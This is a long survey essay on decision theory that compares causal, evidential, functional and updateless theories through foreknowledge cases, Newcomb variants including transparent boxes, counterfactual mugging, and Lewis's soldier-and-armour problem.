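Using the chances is less foolish than it looks. Applying CDT means working out what would happen if the agent bought the ticket, and when nobody can say for certain what an act would lead to, the chance of each result given the act seems a reasonable guide. Gallow thinks that Lewis's version of CDT in effect works this way. In a chancy world, each of Lewis's hypotheses K specifies the chance each outcome would have under each act. The coin is fair whether or not the agent buys the ticket, so there is only one K to consider, and the value of buying is its value given that the coin is fair.

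Working out that value still requires a probability of heads, which Lewis gets from his *Principal Principle*. Under this principle, roughly, an agent who knows the objective chance of an event should have a credence equal to it. Gallow explains in his earlier draft that the principle turns Lewis's formula into an average weighted by chances.

However, Lewis made an exception for evidence he called *inadmissible*, such as seeing in a crystal ball how a chancy process will turn out. Suppose somebody learns that a coin is fair and that it will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. Lewis thought it would be an "obvious blunder" for her to stay 50% confident of heads. By the same reasoning, the agent in FOREKNOWN LOSS should be certain of tails, so the ticket is worth −$50.

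Lewis's formula can therefore give either answer, depending on whether the probability of heads comes from the coin or from everything the agent knows. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price, 2011) argues that Lewis's writings support both readings. Lewis did not choose between them. In the paper that set out his version of CDT, he put aside agents who think they may have foreknowledge, calling such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Price thinks this is an unsatisfactory way for a causal theorist to avoid defeat, because Newcomb's problem is extraordinary too.

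### Three ways to avoid buying the ticket

Ned Hall, Christopher Meacham and Jack Spencer deny that the coin is still fair. According to Gallow, they hold that if the oracle has given the agent knowledge, the chance of tails is above 50%, and Spencer puts the chance of heads at zero. The ticket's expected value calculated from the chances is then also −$50.

On Price's account, Hall compares chance to an expert who is very good at judging what any piece of evidence supports. An agent should follow the chances given everything she knows, and if she knows what the oracle announced, those chances already take it into account. No evidence is inadmissible on this view, so the Principal Principle needs no exception.

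Spencer (2018) follows Hall in using *crystal ball* broadly, for anything in the present that carries information about undetermined parts of the future. Magical tea leaves and a time traveller's brain would both count. Spencer denies that crystal balls are possible. If he is right, an oracle could know how the coin will land only if the result were already determined, and the agent would never have to choose between relying on the chances and relying on the oracle. Gallow says that Spencer took this position specifically to rescue CDT from apparent counterexamples.

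This keeps the chance-based formula but strains the idea of chance somewhat. The oracle's announcement does not alter the coin's shape or how somebody will throw it. Anyone who thinks the chance of heads depends on such facts will want to keep calling the coin fair, as Gallow does. He thinks the agent should change her credence but still take the chance to be 50%, so the formula has to use the chances differently.

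Howard Sobel and Wlodek Rabinowicz noticed that the chance-based calculation goes wrong even for acts that the agent actually performs. Suppose she buys the ticket and the coin lands tails. The result of buying it should then be a loss of $50, but the calculation still gives an average of $25. A requirement called *strong centering* prevents this error. Under this requirement, if the agent performs an act in a possible world, then that same world is what would result from her performing it. Lewis's theory of "what if" statements has a similar requirement, but he rejected it in his decision theory, and Gallow finds his reason unclear.

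Gallow agrees with strong centering but shows that it is too weak by itself. It corrects the value of buying only in the worlds where the agent buys. In the worlds where she refuses, the calculation still uses the 50% chance, so buying still seems to be worth $25. Let q be her credence that she will buy the ticket. Given the oracle's news, its expected utility is then:

q × (−$50) + (1 − q) × $25 = $25 − $75q

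This is zero when q is 1/3. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will buy the ticket, buying is worth $17.50 and CDT recommends it. If she takes the advice and her credence rises to 50%, buying is worth −$12.50 and CDT recommends refusing. But once she is confident that she will refuse, CDT recommends buying again.

CDT's advice is prediction-sensitive in other cases too, and Gallow thinks there is usually something right about it. In those cases, whichever option the agent settles on, she has reason to expect that the other would have been better. But here, an agent who refuses the ticket knows that the coin will land tails, so she has no reason to think that buying it would have been better.

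Gallow's own repair starts from something the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser noticed. Somebody turns down a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. It seems certain, not just 50% likely, that she would have won if she had bet. Betting doesn't affect the coin, so people hold the result fixed when they imagine her betting. Gallow generalises this into a principle of *causal independence*: whatever an agent's choice does not causally affect stays the same when she considers acting differently.

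The methods differ in the value they give to buying the ticket in each of the four possible situations:

| What actually happens | Chances alone | With strong centering | With causal independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys, heads | $25 | $100 | $100 |
| She refuses, heads | $25 | $25 | $100 |
| She buys, tails | $25 | −$50 | −$50 |
| She refuses, tails | $25 | $25 | −$50 |

The oracle has ruled out the two situations in which the coin lands heads. Because the coin and the purchase are causally independent, buying the ticket is worth −$50 in both remaining situations, so CDT recommends refusing however likely the agent thinks she is to buy. Before she hears from the oracle, she gives heads and tails equal credence, and the ticket is worth $25, which is the correct value. Hitchcock's rule, on which the agent takes foreknowledge into account last, also gives −$50 once the oracle has spoken.

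Gallow's principle does not help in a slightly different case. Suppose the coin will be tossed only if the agent buys the ticket, and the oracle announces that there will be no heads. The result of the toss now depends on her choice, so the principle no longer holds it fixed. If she refuses, there is no toss, and buying would have given her a fair chance of $100. If she buys, she is certain to lose. With strong centering, the expected utility of buying is again $25 − $75q, so the advice is unstable again. EDT's advice is stable, because everyone who buys the ticket after hearing this announcement loses $50.

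### Two tips from Satan

Price uses two cases to argue that such repairs do not go far enough for a causal theorist. He calls the first CHEWCOMB, short for "chancy Newcomb problem". God offers the agent a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. Satan, who can see the future, then confirms that the coin is fair but adds that it lands tails about 99% of the time when she bets.

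In BOXY CHEWCOMB, God offers the agent an opaque box that she can collect tomorrow. It will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. She may also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Satan tells her that the coin lands tails in 99% of the future cases where people take only the opaque box, and heads in 99% of the cases where they take both.

| | Expected value by the chances | Expected value by Satan's tip |
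|---|---|---|
| CHEWCOMB: bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| CHEWCOMB: bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |
| BOXY CHEWCOMB: opaque box only | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| BOXY CHEWCOMB: both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |

Most people would bet on tails in CHEWCOMB, and Lewis's exception supports them. Price argues that they should then take only the opaque box in BOXY CHEWCOMB, because that also follows Satan's evidence when it conflicts with the chances. A causal theorist will want to say that the two tips differ. Satan's second tip makes the agent's choice a sign of how the coin will land, and CDT excludes this kind of evidence from the value of an act.

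To block this answer, Price changes CHEWCOMB so that the agent may decline to bet, in which case the coin has an even chance of landing tails. Satan's 99% is now conditional on her betting. In Price's view, Lewis's CDT must therefore ignore the tip and recommend heads, because Lewis insisted on probabilities that are not conditional on the act. But declining a free bet is pointless, and it would be strange if merely having that option changed which side she should bet on.

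This leaves Lewis with three unattractive positions. If he recommends heads with and without the extra option, he ignores his own exception to the Principal Principle. If he recommends tails in both cases, he abandons his version of CDT. If he recommends tails only when the agent has to bet, his advice depends on an option that she has no reason to take.

A causal theorist can recommend tails both times, because the agent's unconditional credence in heads can take account of how likely she is to bet. Let b be her credence that she will bet at all. Her overall credence in heads is then 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b). Betting on tails is better than betting on heads when this is below one third, that is, when b is above about 34%. Since a bet costs her nothing and may win her something, she should be nearly certain that she will bet. Her credence in heads is then close to 1%, so she should bet on tails,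 just as she should without the extra option.

Price has grounds to resist this calculation, because he thinks an agent who is still deliberating has no credence about what she will do. But anyone who allows such credences can follow Satan's first tip without following the second. In BOXY CHEWCOMB, as in Newcomb's problem, the causal formula puts taking both boxes $1,000 ahead, however confident the agent is that the million will be there.

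The cases differ because in CHEWCOMB Satan has the same information about the coin whichever side the agent bets on, while in BOXY CHEWCOMB his information depends on which option she takes.

Price anticipates a simpler version of this reply, which is that the two cases differ because of the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Someone who bets on tails and wins $50 would have won nothing by betting on heads, so she hasn't passed up a larger prize. But if she takes only the opaque box and finds the million, a causal theorist can point out that she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes.

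### Price's EviCausalism

Price answers by denying that she would have had the extra $1,000. He applies Hall's treatment of chance to causation. On the resulting view, which he calls *EviCausalism*, one thing causally depends on another if an expert evidential reasoner would treat it as doing so when deciding what to do. More exactly, suppose the expert is working out the value of doing an act A and cares whether an outcome B happens. B depends on A if her probability for B given A then differs from her probability for B.

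An expert using Satan's tip would give tails a higher probability if the agent took only the opaque box. On Price's definition, taking one box therefore helps to cause tails. If the agent had taken both boxes, the coin would probably have landed heads and she would have had only $1,000. So CDT recommends taking one box, as EDT does. The same holds in Newcomb's problem, provided that, from the agent's own point of view, her choice is evidence about the prediction.

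Price allows an alternative to the new definition. A causal theorist could keep the ordinary notion of causation and allow exceptions to CDT, just as Lewis kept the ordinary notion of chance and allowed exceptions to the Principal Principle. In either case, Price thinks the agent should take one box. He rejects only the view that causal theorists usually defend, in which causation has its ordinary meaning and CDT has no exceptions.

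To show what he thinks is wrong with that combination, Price imagines a "mad-dog objectivist" who insists on betting on heads in CHEWCOMB whatever Satan has told him. The objectivist says that the other players, who grow rich by betting on tails, are being rewarded for irrationality. Price thinks that two-boxers make the same mistake about causation. Lewis had demanded that nobody call a feature of the world "chance" without showing how knowledge of it could guide credence, and Price makes the same demand about causation and choice. Lewis thought the debate over Newcomb's problem was a standoff, which Price takes as a sign that Lewis had no independent argument for letting causal beliefs guide choice in such cases.

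Bourne and Caddick Bourne accept the comparison. They consider it viable to bet on heads in CHEWCOMB and expect to end up poorer, since two-boxers already expect to end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. This is consistent, but an agent who never lets foreknowledge override the chances must also buy the ticket in FOREKNOWN LOSS, paying $50 for a prize she has excellent reason to believe she won't get.

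Their other reply to Price is stronger. Price thinks the taunt about the missing $1,000 loses its force because an EviCausalist denies that she would have gained the money by taking both boxes. But two-boxers have always denied that they would have gained a million by taking one box, and one-boxers still ask them why they aren't rich. So the causal theorist can still use her own taunt even if causation is redefined.

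### Correlations that survive a random choice

EviCausalism seems to give absurd results in more familiar cases. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often than other people, so deciding to smoke looks like evidence of having the gene. If causal dependence followed the evidence, an agent could apparently cause herself to lack the gene by refusing a cigarette.

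Price agrees that this would be ridiculous but denies that his view leads to it. He thinks the agent has misjudged her evidence. One argument for this, the *tickle defence*, is that the gene could influence a rational agent's choice only through her desires and beliefs. If she already knows that she has an urge to smoke, she has whatever evidence the urge provides about the gene, and smoking gives her no more.

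Price also proposes a test that he hopes both sides can accept, which is to ask whether the correlation would remain if a random device made people's choices for them. In the smoking case, people assigned not to smoke would have the gene as often as anyone else, so the agent may smoke. But if Newcomb's predictor could foresee even random choices, people assigned to take one box would still become rich, so Price recommends one-boxing. A more realistic predictor, who relied on knowing people's characters, would fail to foresee random choices, and Price's theory would then recommend taking both boxes. His argument for one-boxing therefore depends on something very close to foreknowledge.

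A causal theorist can also use this test to reply. Experimenters assign treatments at random to find out what causes what. If the coin in BOXY CHEWCOMB still landed tails 99% of the time when a random device told people to take one box, this would be good evidence that taking one box affects the coin. The agent should then doubt that her choice has no effect, however odd the causation would be. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, note that if declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have put the million in the box, ordinary CDT recommends one-boxing too. They think the possibility of such unusual causation creates a dilemma for causal theorists. But it also makes EviCausalism less necessary, since a causal theorist can take one box on the evidence of an ordinary, though backward, causal link.

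If the agent remains certain that her choice does not affect the coin, correcting the probabilities solves only part of the problem. It is enough in FOREKNOWN LOSS and CHEWCOMB, where the bad advice comes from using the coin's 50% chance instead of her credence in tails. But in BOXY CHEWCOMB, a causal theorist and an evidential theorist could agree on every credence, including the 99% credence in tails given that the agent takes one box, and still choose differently. Both think she should maximise expected utility, but they disagree about whether to calculate an act's expected utility using credences conditional on that act.

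## Two transparent boxes and the case for choosing policies

Evidential and causal theorists agree about Newcomb's problem if the agent can see the money. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss a version by Gary Drescher in which both boxes are transparent. The small one contains $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the large one if and only if she expected the agent to leave the small box behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees $1,000,000 in the large box.

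She can take both boxes and get $1,001,000, or take only the large one and get $1,000,000. CDT recommends taking both, as it did when the box was closed. EDT now recommends the same. Once she is certain that the million is there, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so the best news she can get is that she took the extra $1,000. A good predictor can follow this reasoning too, so agents who accept it hardly ever find the large box full, even though neither calculation seems to contain a mistake.

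### What each policy is worth

The agent might see the large box full or empty. A policy assigns one of two acts to each case, so there are four policies. The prediction depends only on the act assigned to the full box.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Chance that it is full | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | 99% | $990,000 |
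| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | 1% | $10,010 |

The first figure is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, and the third is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000. Leaving the small box when the large one is full is therefore worth about $979,000 more than always taking both, even though it costs the agent $1,000 each time she does it.

The best policy also earns $10 more on average than one-boxing does when the box is closed, because an agent who sees that the large box is empty can take the small one as well. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats this as a point in favour of functional decision theory, since a good theory should do better with more information. EDT's followers do much worse with more information, averaging $990,000 when the box is closed and $11,000 when it is open. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that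 EDT's followers would therefore pay for a blindfold.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) observes that when both boxes are transparent, the question of why two-boxers aren't rich is a problem for EDT as well as CDT. But whether two-boxers do worse depends on which agents we compare. If 1,000 agents follow the best policy and another 1,000 always take both boxes, about 990 of the first group and 10 of the second will see a million. The first group is far richer overall, but among the agents who see a full box, those who take both are each $1,000 richer than those who don't. The dispute is about whether an agent who sees a full box should choose as though she did not know it was full.

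### Acting as one would have promised to act

Yudkowsky and Soares think many people already accept this kind of choice in a different setting. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, she gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. An agent who knows she will follow this advice cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her behind.

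Paying the driver has the same structure as leaving the small box. In both cases somebody provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if they expect the agent to give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because the stories differ in how vividly they describe the money and the danger, or because keeping the money feels like betraying someone who saved the agent's life. The second explanation partly undermines their use of the driver case, because if people would pay out of gratitude, their willingness to pay is no evidence about what a person who cares only about money should do with the boxes.

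The hitchhiker's promise suggests why people find one-boxing attractive. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in a class he taught were following EDT. Instead, they argued that committing to one box would make the predictor likely to put in the million. After some discussion, many agreed that this argument also supports leaving the small box when both are transparent.

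A causal theorist can accept much of this. If she hears about the transparent boxes before the prediction, then according to CDT she should bind herself to leave the small one and be willing to pay up to about $979,000 for a reliable way to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Behaving this way would save the agent the cost of binding herself and help her even if nobody had warned her.

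The causal theorist can stop before that last step, because once the prediction has been made, leaving the $1,000 behind only loses her $1,000. Some causal theorists, including (according to Yudkowsky and Soares) James Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that the rational plan and the rational act can differ in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd to call a theory correct when, by its own standards, its followers should stop using it before they next meet a predictor. That is a reason to want a different theory, but it does not show that the causal theorist is wrong about the boxes in front of her.

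### Timeless, functional and updateless decision theory

Three related theories try to make the best policy and the rational act coincide. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the earliest version of *timeless decision theory* (TDT). An agent who follows it treats her choice as the result of a computation that a good predictor has also carried out, or has modelled closely enough to reach the same answer. She proceeds as follows:

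1. She builds a model of her situation in which both her act and the prediction depend on that computation.
2. She updates the model on what she has observed.
3. She supposes, for each possible act, that the computation recommends it, and works out the expected utility.
4. She does the act with the highest expected utility.

When the box is closed, she takes one box, because supposing that the computation outputs "take one box" changes both her act and the likely prediction. If the boxes are open and she has already updated on seeing the million, the large box is full in every case she compares, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

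*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, treats observations differently. The agent thinks of her way of deciding as a mathematical function from observations to acts. Her model has one variable for the function's output when she sees a full box and another for its output when she sees an empty one. When she sees the million, she uses the observation only to select which variable she is now setting, and she still counts the cases in which the box is empty. She then supposes that the function returns each act in turn, follows the effects on the prediction, the box and her own behaviour, and chooses the act with the best average result.

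Yudkowsky and Soares work through the numbers. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty. If the function returns "leave the small box" when the large one is full, her expected winnings are:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

If it returns "take both", they are:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

The first sum is larger whatever q is. With q = 1, the two sums are $990,010 and $11,000, as in the table. So the agent leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million, because when she imagines taking the $1,000, she imagines a situation in which she would probably have seen an empty box.

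This does not require her to believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if we imagine one working correctly and giving a different answer, we should not imagine the other still giving 7,336. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It includes causal dependence but not mere statistical correlation, such as that between a gene and smoking.

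The comparison also shows where FDT is incomplete. Just as the sum can't come out differently, an agent's function that returns "leave the small box" could not have returned anything else for the same input. FDT nevertheless has her work out what would follow if it had. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account of how to reason about such impossibilities, or of how an agent could discover from evidence what depends on her decision function. In the calculations above, they stipulate the dependence. Most people would probably draw the same connections in a case with a predictor, but the theory offers no independent test to a critic who doubts that the prediction depends on the agent's choice in any relevant sense.

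Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent chooses a whole policy. She calculates the expected utility of every available policy, using the probabilities she held before observing anything, and selects the best. She uses her observations only afterwards, to look up which act the policy assigns to them. In the transparent boxes case, she chooses the policy in the top row of the table and then carries it out.

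FDT and UDT are closely related. Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred version of FDT also compares policies, but that this matters only in certain problems with several agents. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes FDT as a combination of two separable ideas: refusing to update, and replacing ordinary causation with a broader kind of dependence. It adds that choosing policies is not enough by itself. An agent who compares policies after updating on the full box will value every policy of taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and every policy of leaving the small box at $1,000,000, so she will still take both.

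### Being in two places at once

Some defenders explain the agent's influence over the box by saying that she makes her choice more than once. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* says that a person can control whatever comes after any point where her decision algorithm runs, even if another copy of it runs later. The predictor runs or models the algorithm before filling the box, so on this view she can control the contents, but not anything that happened before the algorithm was first run or modelled.

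This reasoning can lead even a causal theorist to leave the small box if the predictor works in a particular way. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers how different methods of simulation would affect the reasoning of CDT and EDT, and suggests that uncertainty about one's location can be enough to change it. Suppose the predictor finds out what the agent would do by running a perfect simulation of her in front of a full box. The agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the original. If she gives each an even chance and cares about what the original will earn, leaving the small box has about a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in a million and a 50% chance of costing $1,000, for an expected gain of roughly $499,000.

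This is ordinary causal reasoning, and it doesn't require her to ignore anything she has seen. But it works only if she might be the simulation. If the predictor relies on a personality test or a written proof about her reasoning, no simulated person sees a full box. CDT and EDT then recommend taking both boxes again, while FDT and UDT still recommend leaving the small one.

### Paying after the coin has landed

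With the transparent boxes, the agent who leaves $1,000 behind still gets a million. In a case called *counterfactual mugging*, the agent can give up money and get nothing in return. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. The agent learns about this arrangement and that the coin landed tails at the same time.

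Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying only costs the agent $100, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. TDT also recommends refusing if she updates on the coin first, because she then gives heads no weight and the $10,000 no longer counts in her calculation. UDT recommends paying, and so does FDT if she keeps heads in her model, as FDT requires.

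| | What the agent compares | Does she update first? | Two full boxes | Coin landed tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The effects of each act | Yes | Take both | Refuse |
| EDT | The news value of each act | Yes | Take both | Refuse |
| TDT | Results of a shared computation | Yes | Take both | Refuse |
| FDT | Outputs of her decision function | No | Leave the small box | Pay |
| UDT | Policies | No | Leave the small box | Pay |

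This case separates two ideas that are easy to confuse in the transparent Newcomb problem. A shared computation connects the agent's answer to the predictor's behaviour, and TDT already includes that connection. But the connection doesn't affect her decision unless she still cares about a result of the coin toss that she knows did not happen. After tails, people who refuse to pay always have $100 more than people who pay. Paying succeeds only in the sense that it belongs to the plan she would have chosen before the toss. Someone could reasonably leave the small box in the transparent problem and still refuse to pay here.

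### Is expected utility itself the mistake?

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant draws a more radical conclusion from updateless choice. He argues that the whole concept of expected-utility maximisation is a mistake, because the arguments for it assume that agents stop caring about possible worlds that their observations rule out. An agent who would pay in the counterfactual mugging still cares about those worlds.

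He targets a family of arguments for the *independence axiom*, one of the assumptions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility. According to the axiom, an agent who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. Yudkowsky has defended the axiom with a story in which an agent who violates it loses money and gets nothing in return.

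Suppose a switch has two settings. Setting A pays $1 million for certain, and setting B pays $5 million with a probability of 90%. The switch works only if a fair coin lands heads; if it lands tails, the agent gets nothing. Many people would choose A if there were no coin. But with the coin, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives a 45% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people would choose B. This pair of preferences violates the independence axiom, because the coin mixes the same 50% chance of nothing into both options.

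An agent with these preferences starts with the switch at A and pays a penny to move it to B. The coin lands heads. After updating on this, she faces a choice between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. She has spent two pennies to end up where she began. The usual lesson is that she should give up one of her preferences.

Garrabrant answers that she pays the second penny only because she has forgotten about tails. An updateless agent with the same preferences compares complete plans before the toss. Her favourite plan is to move the switch to B and leave it there, so she pays one penny and keeps to the plan when the coin lands heads. She does not lose money for nothing, and she can still prefer the certain million in a situation with no coin. Nor does sticking to her plans require her to accept the independence axiom already,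 as one might object, because she only has to carry them out.

The counterfactual mugging does not directly violate the axiom, which applies only if the rest of the mixture stays the same. Refusing to pay seems better than paying, yet a plan that includes paying is better than one that includes refusing. But the two plans also differ in what the agent gets on heads, which is $10,000 if the plan includes paying and nothing if it includes refusing. Paying is therefore compatible with maximising expected utility, as long as the agent calculates it for policies.

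The most obvious reply to Garrabrant is that FDT and UDT are themselves theories of expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in EDT, CDT and FDT alike, the agent multiplies values by probabilities, and that the theories differ only about which probabilities to use for what would happen if she acted. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by Joyce that any agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will choose as if maximising an expectation.

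Garrabrant accepts that their theories take this form but denies that they have justified it. A theorem of this kind shows what follows from the conditions but gives an updateless agent no reason to meet them. The agent could instead start with any consistent ranking of gambles, work out which gamble each policy amounts to, and choose the policy whose gamble ranks highest. If her ranking violates independence, her choices will not maximise expected utility under any assignment of values to outcomes.

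A deeper argument also supports him. The story of the switch relies on a conflict between two of the agent's choices. But an agent who chooses a policy for her whole life makes only one choice, so she has no other choice for it to conflict with. There might be conflicts among the choices she would have made if some of the policies had been unavailable, but she will never face those situations, and she loses nothing from such conflicts.

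Most people want their decisions to fit together in some way, both for its own sake and to avoid losing pennies, so if updateless choice leaves nothing for coherence to apply to, that may be a defect in it. On this view, the arguments for expected utility rely on updating without justifying it, and the arguments for not updating leave out coherence, so neither can refute the other. Garrabrant claims only that a rational agent need not have a utility function, and he does not think anybody yet has a satisfactory theory of decision. His argument seems to succeed against the story of the switch, but it removes a reason for maximising expected utility without showing that an agent who does so will choose badly.

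Whether we rank gambles by their averages also makes little difference to the boxes. The best policy gives a 99% chance of $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of $1,000. Always taking both gives a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000. Almost any sensible way of ranking gambles puts the first policy ahead. For somebody who has just seen the million, it matters far more whether she ranks policies or acts.

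### An optimiser that could build a time machine

The post *Time Travel, AI and Transparent Newcomb* applies similar reasoning to a world where time travel is possible but something always prevents paradoxes. Given that history must be consistent, anything that would lead to a paradox is less likely to happen. The post considers people who want to build a powerful optimiser, such as an AI that searches for ways to achieve a goal. If the optimiser would find time machines useful and would probably cause paradoxes with them, its builders should expect their project to go mysteriously wrong. They should expect it to go mysteriously well if they design the optimiser to prevent anyone from building time machines.

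Some illustrative numbers make the second claim easier to understand. Suppose the project would ordinarily succeed half the time, and that if it fails, there is a 60% chance that somebody else builds a time machine and causes a paradox. Suppose also that if the project succeeds, the optimiser would cause a paradox 90% of the time. The probability of success without a paradox is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability of failure without a paradox is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Given that no paradox occurs, the chance of success is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. If the optimiser would instead reliably prevent paradoxes, the probability of success without a paradox is 0.5, and the chance of success given no paradox rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%.

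The improvement depends entirely on the 60%. If nobody else were going to build a time machine, failure would be just as consistent as success, and the project's chance would stay at 50%. The calculation also assumes that conditioning on consistency is the right rule for weighting histories, which is open to doubt. In the comments, one reader mocked the idea of a universe with a mysterious will that people can trick or bargain with, and another objected that a stable timeline is a separate assumption from time travel.

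The post's title compares this to the transparent boxes, presumably because an optimiser that already exists is like an agent who already sees the million. Destroying time machines can no longer help to bring the optimiser into existence, just as leaving the $1,000 can no longer help to fill the large box. Yet optimisers disposed to destroy time machines are more likely to exist, as agents disposed to leave the small box are more likely to find the large one full. The post concludes that destroying time machines would be a *convergent instrumental goal*, meaning one that agents with very different final aims would all tend to pursue.

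This conclusion goes a little too far. The argument helps predict which optimisers will exist, but it doesn't give an existing one a reason to keep destroying time machines, unless that optimiser chooses by policy or has some separate use for a world without them. The comparison also leaves out the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent leaves the small box because somebody has modelled her decision function, whereas the optimiser's behaviour is linked to its own creation only because some histories are impossible, which requires no modelling. FDT does not clearly determine whether this link is a genuine dependence or a correlation that the optimiser should ignore.

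### Boxes filled from a record of the future

In FLUKOMB, the machine fills the box using an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the agent takes. Her taking one box causes the record, and the record causes the machine to put in the million. Joyce would deny that this is a Newcomb problem, because he requires the agent to believe that what she does will not affect the prediction (quoted in Bourne and Caddick Bourne). In a 1970 paper, Newcomb held that a device for sending messages into the past was impossible because it would allow contradictions.

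Bourne and Caddick Bourne think part of the original problem survives, because the two theories can recommend the same act for different reasons. To take one box in FLUKOMB, a causal theorist needs to know that her choice affects the contents, whereas an evidential theorist needs to know only that the two are correlated. Price thinks what to call such cases is only a question of terminology. He seems right that the name matters little, but the change in the causal facts removes the standard argument for two-boxing.

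Bourne and Caddick Bourne's two-boxer can at least say that she gave herself "a shot at £1,001,000". But if the record is always accurate, nobody can leave with that amount, because the machine would have to have received a record of one box when the agent took two. The two-boxer is like somebody who bets on a time traveller killing his grandfather, because she could win the prize only in a history that contradicts itself. She can still say that she never turned down money on purpose, but that concerns only how her choice looks and gives her no prospect of a better result.

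Bourne and Caddick Bourne mention that an agent who expects accidents may begin to care about which accident she has. If the only way to win the million while reaching for both boxes is to break an arm, the attempt is worth less to her than it would be if she cared only about the money. They set this complication aside because it changes the problem, but it can only make two-boxing less attractive.

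FLUKOMB becomes stranger if both boxes are transparent. The agent then sees the contents before she acts, and the record of her act determines them. If we ignore accidents, each of the four policies allows a different set of consistent histories.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Consistent histories | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take both | Full, or empty | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
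| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | Full only | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty only | $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | None | None |

With a 99% reliable predictor, the policy in the top row was the best by $10. With a record from the future, that policy allows a history in which the agent sees an empty box, takes both, and so causes the box to be empty. If the two possible histories have equal weight, the policy is worth $500,500. The policy in the second row is worth $1,000,000, because an agent who would leave the small box even when the other is empty makes the empty box impossible. She gets the million because she is willing to leave with nothing, which she never has to do unless there is an accident.

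## Armour for a soldier who has been told he will survive

When both boxes in FLUKOMB are transparent, the agent sees an effect of her choice before she makes it. The soldier deciding tonight whether to spend his savings on armour is in much the same position. If armour keeps him alive tomorrow, it also helps cause the report of his survival that he has already heard.

Lewis described this case in a 1982 letter to Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had criticised Lewis's version of CDT. Rabinowicz's *Letters from Long Ago* (2009) includes the relevant passages and his reply, which Lewis never answered. Price's *The Lion, the 'Which?' and the Wardrobe* (2009) also includes some of the correspondence.

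Lewis believed that time travel and precognition were logically possible, and that suitable evidence could convince a perfectly rational agent that he had news from the future. But he had no idea whether the soldier should buy the armour, and wrote that "there are excellent reasons both ways". He wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might presuppose something that fails in such a case. He also thought that keeping the savings could appeal even to people who had what he considered the correct two-boxing intuitions about Newcomb's problem, so he did not think EDT fully explained its appeal.

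### What the armour is worth

Gallow, who calls the case PAUPER'S PROBLEM, gives the soldier a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it. Surviving is worth 100 to the soldier, and keeping his savings is worth 10 whether or not he lives.

| | He survives | He dies |
|---|---|---|
| Buys armour | 100 | 0 |
| Keeps his savings | 110 | 10 |

Before the soldier hears from the oracle, buying armour is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and not buying it is worth 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20, so he should buy it. Then the oracle tells him that he will survive, but not whether he will be wearing armour.

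If the soldier is certain that the report is true, EDT recommends keeping his savings. Given the report, he survives whether or not he buys armour, so buying is worth 100 and not buying is worth 110. Hitchcock's rule, on which the agent takes foreknowledge into account last, gives the same two figures.

CDT requires considering what would have happened if the soldier had acted differently. If he buys the armour and survives, then without it he would have had only a 10% chance of surviving, so not buying would have been worth 20. If he keeps his savings and survives, then buying the armour would have given him a 90% chance of surviving, and would have been worth 90. Strong centering requires the act he actually performs to be evaluated by its actual result.

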